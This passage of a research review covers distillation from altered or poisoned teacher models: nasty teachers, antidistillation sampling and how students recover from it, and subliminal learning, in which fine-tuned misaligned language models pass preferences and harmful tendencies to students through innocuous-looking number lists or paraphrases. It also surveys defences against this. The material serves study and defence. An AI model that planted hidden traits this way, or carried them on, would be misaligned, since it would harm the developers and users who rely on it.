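| Tiny-ImageNet, ShuffleNetV2 | 55.74% | 58.09% | 23.16% | +32.58 | 34.93 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 51.72% | 55.99% | 1.82% | +49.90 | 54.17 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 58.73% | 61.45% | 44.73% | +14.00 | 16.72 |

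Every student would have been more accurate trained alone than with the altered teacher. The alteration did more damage than this gap in each row shows, because a normal teacher would have helped. The normal teacher didn't help in one further test, where the student, ResNet-50, was larger than its teacher. ResNet-50 reached 94.98% on CIFAR-10 alone, 94.45% with the normal teacher and 93.13% with the altered one. The alteration accounted for only 1.32 of the 1.85 points lost relative to training alone, since learning from the smaller network did slight harm even when the teacher was normal.

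Ma and colleagues suggest that small students suffer most because they rely more on the teacher's guidance. That can't fully explain the results for MobileNetV2, which is about as accurate as ShuffleNetV2 when trained alone but whose accuracy fell almost to chance. They mention that training sometimes diverged, meaning it never settled on a solution. If that happened with MobileNetV2, a more cautious training procedure might have avoided some of the drop.

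### How an accurate teacher can mislead

A teacher's accuracy depends only on which class it ranks first, but a student also learns from the probabilities the teacher gives the other classes. Suppose an altered teacher gives the husky photo scores of 10 for "dog", 7 for "truck" and 0 for "wolf". The probabilities are 95%, 5% and almost zero, so the teacher classifies the photo correctly. At a temperature of 4, which Ma and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the probabilities become 64%, 30% and 5%. A student that matches them learns that huskies look a lot like trucks and very little like wolves.

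The real altered teachers behaved similarly. For a single photo, the normal network's flattened probabilities had one peak, while the altered network's had several, often for unrelated classes such as "bird" and "dog". The two networks had similar internal representations of the photos, and the alteration mostly changed the final layer, which turns those representations into scores.

A student that copied the altered teacher perfectly on every possible photo would be exactly as accurate as the teacher, so the harm must come from imperfect copying. The student has to fit a complicated pattern of false similarities, and it matches that pattern less closely on new photos than on those it trained on.

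A teacher can make its student worse without anybody intending it. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) analyses a teacher that generalises well but is confident about a feature that its student is too limited to represent, so the student memorises noise instead. Limited capacity can't fully explain the harm from altered teachers, though, because students with the same design as the teacher also lost accuracy.

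### What the student can do

Ma and colleagues trained students with a weight of 0.9 on matching the teacher and 0.1 on matching the correct labels. The weight on the teacher is in effect a collaboration level. Lowering it reduced the harm, but Ma and colleagues point out that it also reduces what a student can gain from any teacher, so a copier can't escape the defence and still copy effectively. That is a fair argument from the owner's side, but a student that checks its accuracy on labelled photos it has set aside can lower the weight to 0, so it needn't end up much worse than if it had trained alone.

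A student without labelled data can't make this check, but it also has less accuracy to lose. Ma and colleagues tested a student that had no real training images and learned from synthetic ones generated with the teacher's help. The altered teacher reduced the student's accuracy from 92.49% to 86.15% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.06% to 65.67% on CIFAR-100, so the attack damage was 6.34 and 5.39 points. But a student with no data could only guess if it learned alone, so it still gained a great deal from the altered teacher. Its negative transfer gap was about −76 points on CIFAR-10 and −65 on CIFAR-100. Ma and colleagues consider copying a teacher without the training data the more realistic threat.

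Other researchers soon found ways for students to rely on altered teachers and still learn from them. In 2021, Kundu and colleagues introduced "skeptical students", which recover much of the lost accuracy. The teacher's predictions train only a shallow part of the student's network, which limits their influence on the rest. *Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) reports two more techniques, which increased learning from a nasty teacher by up to 68.63%. The largest improvements presumably came from students that had collapsed, like MobileNetV2, since the others had lost far less.

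### Antidistillation sampling

People usually copy a language model by training a student model on the text it writes, because most providers no longer reveal the model's full output probabilities. An owner who wants to make student models worse therefore has to change the text. The most useful text for training is often the reasoning trace, in which the model works through a problem before answering.

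A language model generates text one token at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes these probabilities as the teacher generates text, raising those of tokens that would make a student worse if it trained on them. Because the teacher's owner doesn't know which model the student will be, they use another model, called the proxy, in its place.

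Ideally, the owner would train the proxy on each possible next token and measure how much its loss on a set of test problems rose. With tens of thousands of possible tokens at every step, that would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut:

1. The owner calculates, once, the direction in which to change the proxy's parameters so that its loss on the test problems rises fastest.
2. The owner saves a second copy of the proxy, moved a tiny step in that direction. This copy is slightly worse at the problems.
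3. For each new token, both copies calculate the probabilities of all the possible choices.
4. A token gets a bonus if the worse copy considers it more likely than the original does, and a penalty if it considers it less likely.

The shortcut works because two quantities are the same for very small steps: how much training on a token raises the proxy's loss, and how much making the proxy worse raises the probability of that token. In symbols, the teacher draws the next token x with a probability proportional to

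exp(log p_T(x)/τ + λΔ(x)),

where p_T(x) is the teacher's normal probability, τ is the temperature, Δ(x) is the bonus and λ sets the strength of the alteration. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, and λΔ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the probabilities become 36% and 64%. When both tokens would continue the reasoning equally well, the change costs the user nothing.

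In practice, antidistillation sampling does reduce the teacher's accuracy. Savani and colleagues tested it on two sets of mathematics problems, using a teacher with 7 billion parameters and a proxy and a student from different model families with about 3 billion each. They compared it with raising the temperature, which also makes traces less useful by making them more random. To push the student below its accuracy before distillation, they had to raise the temperature until the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher still had 70% accuracy when the student fell below that level. The student's negative transfer gap was then positive, if learning alone means leaving the student as it was before distillation.

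*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes the trade-off at a milder setting, where a 20% drop in the teacher's accuracy lowers the student's by about 40%. That drop in the teacher's accuracy is a serious drawback for a company whose customers pay for correct answers.

Users also lose more than the teacher's drop in accuracy shows. In one of Savani and colleagues' examples, from a teacher with 70.8% accuracy, the trace starts by repeating the word "fiber" several times and claiming that the model only handles a kind of web request, then solves the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports similar traces that switch language or contain meaningless fragments but still reach the right answer, and argues that tests of such defences should also measure whether the text is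 fluent and usable.

Newer methods are designed to reduce this drawback. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) aims to make poisoned traces harder to detect and reports that they still make students worse. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) returns to altering the teacher itself and produces versions of two language models that are either easier or harder to learn from. The versions that made students worse kept roughly the same benchmark scores as the originals, so a developer who chose a teacher by its scores would have had no warning.

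### How much of the loss students recover

Libon and colleagues repeated the antidistillation experiment with the same models and about 5,200 grade-school mathematics problems, but let the student's developer do more than train on the raw text. The developer first deleted repeated passages from the traces, which required no further access to the teacher and no knowledge of the defence. This alone raised the student's accuracy above its level before distillation at every setting that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. At the stronger settings, it turned a loss in accuracy from distillation into a gain, although the student still learned less than it would have from unaltered traces.

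The developer recovered most of the rest of the student's lost performance by repeating a question up to two more times when the teacher answered it wrongly. With twice as many queries as problems, the student recovered almost fully at the three weakest of the defence's five settings. At the stronger settings, it came close to full recovery with as many queries as an ordinary user would need to get correct answers from the degraded teacher. Because the defence makes honest users repeat questions too, an owner can't easily treat repetition as a sign of copying. Where the provider let users write the start of the model's response, supplying a single word added about 5 more points.

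Asking again requires the developer to know which answers are wrong. This is easy for school mathematics with an answer key, but would be much harder for an essay or a legal opinion. The answer key serves the same purpose as the trusted data used by the filters in earlier sections. Libon and colleagues also cite concurrent work in which the student weights each trace by its estimated value for learning, which made defences of this kind significantly less effective.

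Developers also rarely stop training after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) distilled a small student from teachers with three levels of antidistillation sampling, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. They then trained the student with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. All three levels made the student worse right after distillation. After reinforcement learning, students of the two less altered teachers did almost as well as a student of the unaltered teacher, and better than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone.

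The last comparison determines the negative transfer gap for a developer who would use reinforcement learning anyway. By that measure, the two less altered teachers were still worth learning from. The most altered teacher still did harm, but Javaheri and colleagues attribute this to its being a very bad teacher. It had lost 86% of its performance, and no company could sell such a model. Javaheri and colleagues consider even a 10% loss probably too much.

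Their explanation of why distillation helps also suggests why the effects of mild poisoning fade. Distillation increases the range of problems that a student can solve at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes the successful attempts more common. If the altered traces still show the student roughly how to solve a problem, rewards for correct answers can remove the harmful behaviors it learned from them. The experiments covered only mathematics and students with at most 3 billion parameters, so they don't show how well larger models would recover, or how well any model would recover on tasks without checkable answers.

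### Do developers use such methods?

At least one developer, Google, has said it uses "real-time proactive defenses that can degrade student model performance". The report that lists them, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), doesn't describe how they work or how much worse the students become.

In February 2026, Anthropic announced in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that it was developing safeguards to make its models' outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. In October, it reported early evidence in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. That figure doesn't measure what a student model learns from the data. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Anthropic's programming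 tool showed that the company's servers could insert fake tool definitions into sessions and summarise the model's reasoning between steps.

Several providers use summaries, which withhold information. Withholding reduces how much a student can gain, but it shouldn't cause negative transfer because it gives the student nothing false to learn. Javaheri and colleagues found that even summaries revealed enough for students to benefit. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* particularly emphasizes hiding the reasoning of the company's models. In an internal test, attempts to extract that reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones.

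### Who is the adversary?

The owner of a teacher model sees whoever trains a student on it as the adversary. Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, against its terms of service. It also warns that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. The US government takes the same side in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI. On this view, altering the teacher is a defence, and it works better the more it harms the student's performance.

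For the learner, the altered teacher is a poisoned source, and the defences are the same as against any other poisoning. The US agencies report that the companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures in the data they collect, much as a federated learning server filters its updates. China has rejected the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. The article adds that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could themselves be accused of training on illicitly obtained material, such as pirated books.

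The dispute is about who may learn from whose work. Measuring the harm doesn't settle it, because the harm is the same whether the student is a paying customer with permission or someone training on the model's outputs without it. Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method. An owner can keep an unaltered version of a model for its own students, but outsiders don't have that choice. A nasty teacher misleads every student that matches its probabilities. Antidistillation sampling can be limited to suspicious accounts, but the owner has to guess correctly which accounts those are. Altered text may also spread further than the owner intends. If a customer publishes it, someone who has never used the model could collect it from the web and train on it without knowing its source.

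## Language-model teachers that pass on hidden traits

Owners who alter a teacher model want its students to become less accurate. But a teacher can also pass on a preference or a harmful tendency through text unrelated to that trait, and the students can still do their task well. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues named this subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in April 2026.

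### Owls in lists of numbers

In their main experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls, using a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). They asked it to continue lists of random numbers and discarded any output that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more than 60% of the time. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* that this was 48 percentage points above the baseline.

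The researchers repeated the test with teachers they had fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned, meaning the teachers gave harmful or antisocial answers to ordinary questions. This time they also removed numbers with bad associations. MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026) gives 666 and 911 as examples and reports that the students still picked up dangerous tendencies, including explicit calls for violence or crime.

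Traits can also pass through text other than number lists. Cloud and colleagues also used computer code and worked solutions to maths problems. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) added seven tasks, including lists of names or minerals and summaries of news stories. The effect appeared in every task, but its strength varied. News summaries passed on a preference for whales almost 100% of the time but never passed on a preference for giraffes.

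The traits are hard to find in the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to judge the number lists and gave a model the lists as examples in its prompt. Neither method identified the trait. Shuffling the numbers within each response stopped the trait from transferring, which suggests that the signal does not depend only on how often particular numbers appear.

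### A small step from a shared start

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. As Egan and colleagues summarise it, if a student and teacher start with the same parameters, a single small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher.

The reason is easiest to see when the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Write θ₀ for the shared starting parameters and θ₀ + δ for the teacher's, where δ is small. On a given input, the two models' outputs differ by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The student's first training step is then ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The inner product of this step with δ shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

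δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, whatever the input, and it is zero only if the teacher's change doesn't affect the outputs the student is trained on. If δ came from a small training step that strengthened a trait in the teacher, the student's step strengthens that trait too.

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. Its visible output is a + b, and a also controls its preference for owls. Training moves the teacher's a to 0.1, so its output becomes 0.1. A student with the same base model that learns to match this output moves both parameters to 0.05, and so acquires half the teacher's added preference for owls. If the student has a different base model whose output is b − a, it matches 0.1 by moving b to 0.05 and a to −0.05, which reduces its preference for owls.

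The theorem covers a single training step by a student that starts from the teacher's initial parameters, when the teacher has not moved far from them. Real students take many steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps may no longer move the student towards the teacher, especially if the teacher has moved a long way. The owl experiment is even further from the theorem's conditions, because the teacher had exactly the same parameters as the student and differed only in its prompt.

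Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over many training steps in a small image network that Cloud and colleagues had also studied. The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three that mean nothing, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) calls ghost outputs. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same parameters as the teacher and learned to match the teacher's ghost outputs on images of random noise. Although the student never trained on images of digits, it classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

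The student's training steps pointed towards better digit recognition 78% of the time, but only very slightly, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. This shows that the component caused the transfer. Removing it isn't a practical defence, because calculating it requires knowing the trait. They also tried liminal training, which keeps the student close to its starting point early on, then gradually relaxes that constraint. It had worked on small language models, but here it only reduced accuracy from 55% to 49%.

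### Is this negative transfer?

Subliminal learning often isn't negative transfer by the definition in the first section. A student model trained on a biased teacher's maths solutions may well get better at maths, so the harm shows up in the error only if the error measure includes the unwanted trait.

One can apply the same comparisons to the trait itself, but two sources describe the baseline differently. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, gives 12% as the share of owl answers from students of a teacher with no preference, which would make the 48-point increase a measure of attack damage. MeteoWeb gives 12% as the rate without this training, which would make the increase a measure of the gap. The two measures could differ because fine-tuning on harmless numbers could also change a model's favourite animal.

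Unlike a backdoor, a hidden trait needs no trigger, but developers can still miss it by testing for the wrong trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students often gain more of a related trait than of the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75% of 900 tests with colours, animals and cities, some other trait gained more than the teacher's. A developer who tested only for the teacher's trait could therefore underestimate how much the student had changed.

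The form of the question can also affect whether a trait shows. When Egan and colleagues passed on animal preferences through step-by-step reasoning, the students rarely showed them on the standard questions, but did so more often when the questions also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

### Entangled tokens

There are three competing explanations for how a list of numbers can pass on a preference for owls. Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some tokens are entangled. A language model has far more tokens than internal dimensions, so unrelated tokens partly share a representation. Raising the probability of "087" might then also raise that of "owl". As evidence, they showed that certain numbers make a model more likely to name certain animals, and vice versa.

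Schrodi and colleagues later found that students still acquired the trait when they trained only on tokens that weren't entangled with it. They traced most of the effect to "divergence tokens", the few places where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Masking these tokens, so that the student doesn't learn from them, largely prevents the transfer.

A simpler experiment shows that individual numbers can matter even without a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers and masked the numbers they predicted would push the model away from a chosen animal. This changed which animals the models named as their favourites. But the most effective numbers differed between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe with different random seeds, which a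 fixed link between "087" and "owl" would not explain. Long and Paulo describe the work as preliminary and say they're unsure why the method works.

### A direction the student learns

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that knowing which tokens carry the signal does not explain how the student learns from it. Their explanation is based on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Adding a particular list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations can make a model behave as if it loved cats. They measured how a cat-loving prompt shifts the teacher's activations on average, and how fine-tuning shifts the student's. The two shifts pointed in similar directions.

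They then intervened on both models:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the direction from the prompted teacher while it writes numbers | The student acquires almost none of the trait |
| Add the direction to a teacher with no prompt | The student acquires the trait |
| Undo the student's shift along its learned direction | Over half of the trait-related behaviour disappears |
| Add the student's direction to an untrained model | The model shows the trait |

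The explanation also helps predict which preferences students will learn. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how strongly each animal's direction could make an untrained model name that animal. The strength of this effect correlated at 0.75 with how often students named the animal when their teacher preferred it. The directions for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the untrained model, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals either.

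The signal in each example is weak. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering a steering vector from noisy measurements, and notes that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples.

The effect may also depend on how the student trains. Blank and colleagues found it only with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The trait transferred with Adam, an optimiser that scales the update for each parameter separately, but not with plain gradient descent, where a few parameters with very large gradients overwhelmed the trait's signal.

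A developer who updates every weight may therefore face less risk. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) points out that researchers reliably find the effect through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. Nobody outside the company can tell whether those results also depend on LoRA.

### Structure in the weights

Hadley and Gultepe asked whether the numbers carry any meaning. A model prompted to prefer cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Alternatively, the prompt might change the numbers through accidental connections in the weights that have nothing to do with cats. The student could still learn the preference from those numbers because it has the same connections.

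Hadley and Gultepe tested the two possibilities by adding random noise to the weights of a model and using the noisy version as both teacher and student. The change in the student's preferences became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened the signal if it depended on meaningful connections. This is good evidence that accidental structure helps carry traits, although the researchers don't claim that it is the only cause.

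Hadley and Gultepe's findings partly conflict with those of Blank and colleagues. When they gave the teacher its preference by adding a steering vector, the student learned to imitate that vector, but when they used a prompt, as in the owl experiment, the student acquired the preference but not the vector. They also tried to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teacher's numbers, and failed.

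Some of the disagreement may come from the methods. Blank and colleagues compared the student's shift with the shift that the teacher's own prompt caused. Hadley and Gultepe compared it with a vector they built from requests such as "Tell me about cats". A prompt to love cats may shift activations differently. The two studies also used different models. These differences don't obviously explain why training a vector on the prompted data failed.

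Zhao and Zhong compared measures based on two of the explanations with the actual transfer between 30 traits, using one model in twelve settings. A measure of how far the teacher's direction pushes an untrained model towards each answer had correlations with the transfer of 0.35 to 0.81. Two measures based on entangled tokens had correlations of −0.13 to 0.44. A third measure, of how similarly two traits change the probabilities of all the possible numbers, had higher correlations, of 0.28 to 0.72. The signal may therefore be spread over many numbers, with no single number closely tied to an animal.

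The direction and the accidental connections could be part of the same process. Blank and colleagues argue that a steering vector with a clear meaning also has meaningless side effects specific to one model, and that these side effects are what change the numbers.

### Do traits pass between different base models?

Both explanations imply that a student with a different base model should learn little. Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student shared a base model. Blank and colleagues tested why, using two models, Qwen and OLMo. Adding a trait's direction to a model made it better at predicting numbers that the same model had written with that trait, but adding OLMo's direction to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Two versions of OLMo, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason, were similar enough for the directions to help across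 versions.

However, Draganov and colleagues found in a 2025 blog post, cited by Gisler and colleagues, that answers to general questions could pass a preference between different base models. Some associations with the trait had survived the filtering, so students may have learned from the meaning of the text, which, unlike accidental connections, can pass between any two models. A learner that chooses a teacher with a different base model probably avoids transfer through number lists, but could still pick up traits from ordinary prose.

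### Faithful paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues tested whether prose could pass on a teacher model's preference even when the meaning of the text was fixed. They wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals and had a teacher with a strong preference for a particular animal paraphrase them. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no words related to the animal. They then fine-tuned students on 10,000 of these paraphrases. Teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano.

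Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a teacher with no preference. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The 3.6-point increase for owls could have been due to chance.

The researchers then had the teachers paraphrase sentences that contradicted their preference, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The table shows how often each model named the animal as its favourite. The last column is the rate for students of the neutral teacher plus the reported increase.

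| Animal | Before fine-tuning | Student of neutral teacher | Student of teacher that loves the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 31.8% | 34.4% | 52.5% |
| Eagle | 14.0% | 13.5% | 26.3% |

For dolphins, the damage was 18.1 points and the gap in the trait was 20.7 points. The two are close because paraphrases from a neutral teacher hardly changed the student. A second judge found softened or reversed criticism in fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases, which is probably too few to explain the effect.

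A filter that checks meaning would have correctly approved nearly all of this text, because the paraphrases meant the same as the originals. However, Gisler and colleagues had no human readers check the paraphrases, and they can't rule out subtle differences in meaning. They tested only animal preferences, so it is unknown whether paraphrases can also transmit misalignment.

### Tracing the trait to training examples

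Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour without relying on the example's meaning, usually by comparing two gradients. An example scores high if learning from it changes the model's parameters in the same direction as learning to answer "dog" would. The learner can then remove the highest-scoring examples, or mask the highest-scoring tokens within them.

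Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three such methods on three models with three animals each. They ranked the data, trained one student on the top tenth and another on the bottom tenth, and compared the students' preferences. On their scale, 0 means no difference and 1 means a difference as large as the whole effect of fine-tuning.

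The best method, EK-FAC, also accounts for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. It scored between 0.25 and 1.30 when ranking single tokens, but when ranking whole examples, its result was indistinguishable from zero for three of the nine model-animal combinations. The two simpler methods had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings. EK-FAC worked much better for dogs than for elephants in the same model, and the researchers found no consistent explanation for such differences.

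Ranking by divergence tokens usually worked better for single tokens, but it requires comparison with teachers that have other preferences. All of these methods require the learner to know which trait to look for, and the attribution scores come from a model that has already acquired it. The learner could test that model for the trait and reject the whole dataset, so attribution would mainly help a learner that wanted to keep the rest of the data.

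Hadley and Gultepe suggest a check that takes less compute. When a steering vector gave the teacher its preference, the average gradient of the data correlated with that vector, so a learner could look for this signal before training.

### Agreement between datasets

A learner that buys data for the same task from several suppliers can look for what the datasets have in common. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, propose the following procedure, which doesn't require knowing the trait:

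1. The learner fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset.
2. These models jointly write new answers to all the prompts in the datasets. For each token, a rule combines their probabilities and keeps only what they agree on.
3. The learner fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on the new answers.

One rule compares each model's token probabilities with the base model's. If all the models make a token more likely, or all make it less likely, the rule applies the smallest of their changes to the base model's probability. Otherwise, it keeps the base model's probability. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.

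Suppose the base model gives "panda" a probability of 5%. One fine-tuned model raises this to 40% and another leaves it at 5%, so the rule keeps 5%, whereas averaging would give 22.5%. If the two models raise the probability of a useful token from 1% to 90% and 80%, the rule gives it 80%.

Narang and colleagues tested this rule on two datasets that each taught a model to end its answers with a joke. One also contained number lists from a teacher that favored pandas, and the other contained lists from a teacher that favored eagles. The final student ended 86% of its answers with a joke, and its preferences for the two animals exceeded the base model's by a combined total of only 0.55 points. Training on the merged datasets, or averaging the models' weights, preserved more of the animal preferences.

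The procedure works only if the useful behaviour appears in data from more suppliers than any single harmful behaviour does, and the learner knows which data came from which supplier. It fails if enough suppliers secretly used the same biased teacher, or if one adversary poses as several suppliers. It also can't remove a trait that the base model already had, such as a backdoor in inherited weights.

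Requiring every source to agree can remove a trait that most of them share, a drawback similar to the median's effect on unusual participants in federated learning. In a simpler test with the strictest rule, one of four sources didn't teach the joke, and the joke disappeared from all 128 answers. When the researchers required only three sources to agree, the joke returned in 104 answers. But the looser rule also let more harm through. In a test with medical advice, 1% of answers were bad when one of the four sources was bad, 16% when two were and 45% when three were.

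### Finding a trait that nobody has named

A learner with only one teacher can still collect data from it on many tasks, though it can't compare teachers from different suppliers. Egan and colleagues reason that a trait affects all the teacher's outputs in much the same way, while the skills involved differ from task to task. Their method, STIFLE, therefore looks for the part of the student's training that stays constant across tasks.

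The learner fine-tunes the base model separately on each dataset and records the change in the weights. Let Δ̄ be the average change and S the matrix that describes how the changes vary across datasets. The estimated direction of the trait is S⁻¹Δ̄, rescaled to length 1. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the components of Δ̄ along directions in which the changes vary a lot.

For example, suppose changes along a skill's direction average 10 with a variance of 25, and changes along the trait's direction average 1 with a variance of 0.04. The average change points mostly towards the skill. If the two vary independently, dividing each average by its variance gives 0.4 for the skill and 25 for the trait, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

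To find out what the trait is, the learner exaggerates the model's change along this direction and reads its answers. In the experiments, the exaggerated models mentioned the teacher's favourite animal even when asked unrelated questions. The learner can then write a test for the trait and remove just enough of the direction for the model to pass. Egan and colleagues estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from a model trained on a tenth. This suppressed the animal preferences with almost no loss in task performance.

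STIFLE needs several varied datasets from the same teacher and access to the student's weights. The trait must affect all the datasets similarly and must not be necessary for the tasks. STIFLE returns a direction even when there is no trait, so the learner has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences in one model with LoRA. They leave traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as backdoors, to future work.

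Consensus keeps what datasets from independent suppliers share, because that is probably the skill, whereas STIFLE removes what datasets from one teacher share, because that is probably the trait. Misidentifying where the data came from could therefore cause a learner to keep the trait or remove the skill.

### Provenance and testing the teacher

Draganov and colleagues, whose poisoned data survived eleven data-level defences, recommend combining provenance records with audits of the trained model. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it. Hughes reports that Cloud and colleagues also call for examining the origins of training data.

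Testing the teacher avoids having to find a faint signal in its text. A misaligned teacher gives harmful answers when asked the right questions, even if its number lists look innocent. But the tester has to think of those questions and could miss a backdoor.

The test must also reproduce the conditions in which the teacher wrote the data. In the owl experiment, the preference existed only in the system prompt, so testing the same model without the prompt would have revealed nothing unusual. A useful record would therefore include the prompt, the base model and any later fine-tuning. Someone training a student model could then check whether the teacher and student share a base model and which datasets came from the same teacher.

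Text that a learner collects from the web rarely comes with such a record. The learner can still compare its model before and after training, using questions about many traits, not only those it suspects. To separate the teacher's influence from the ordinary effects of fine-tuning, it would also need a model trained on similar text from a teacher without the trait, as Gisler and colleagues had.
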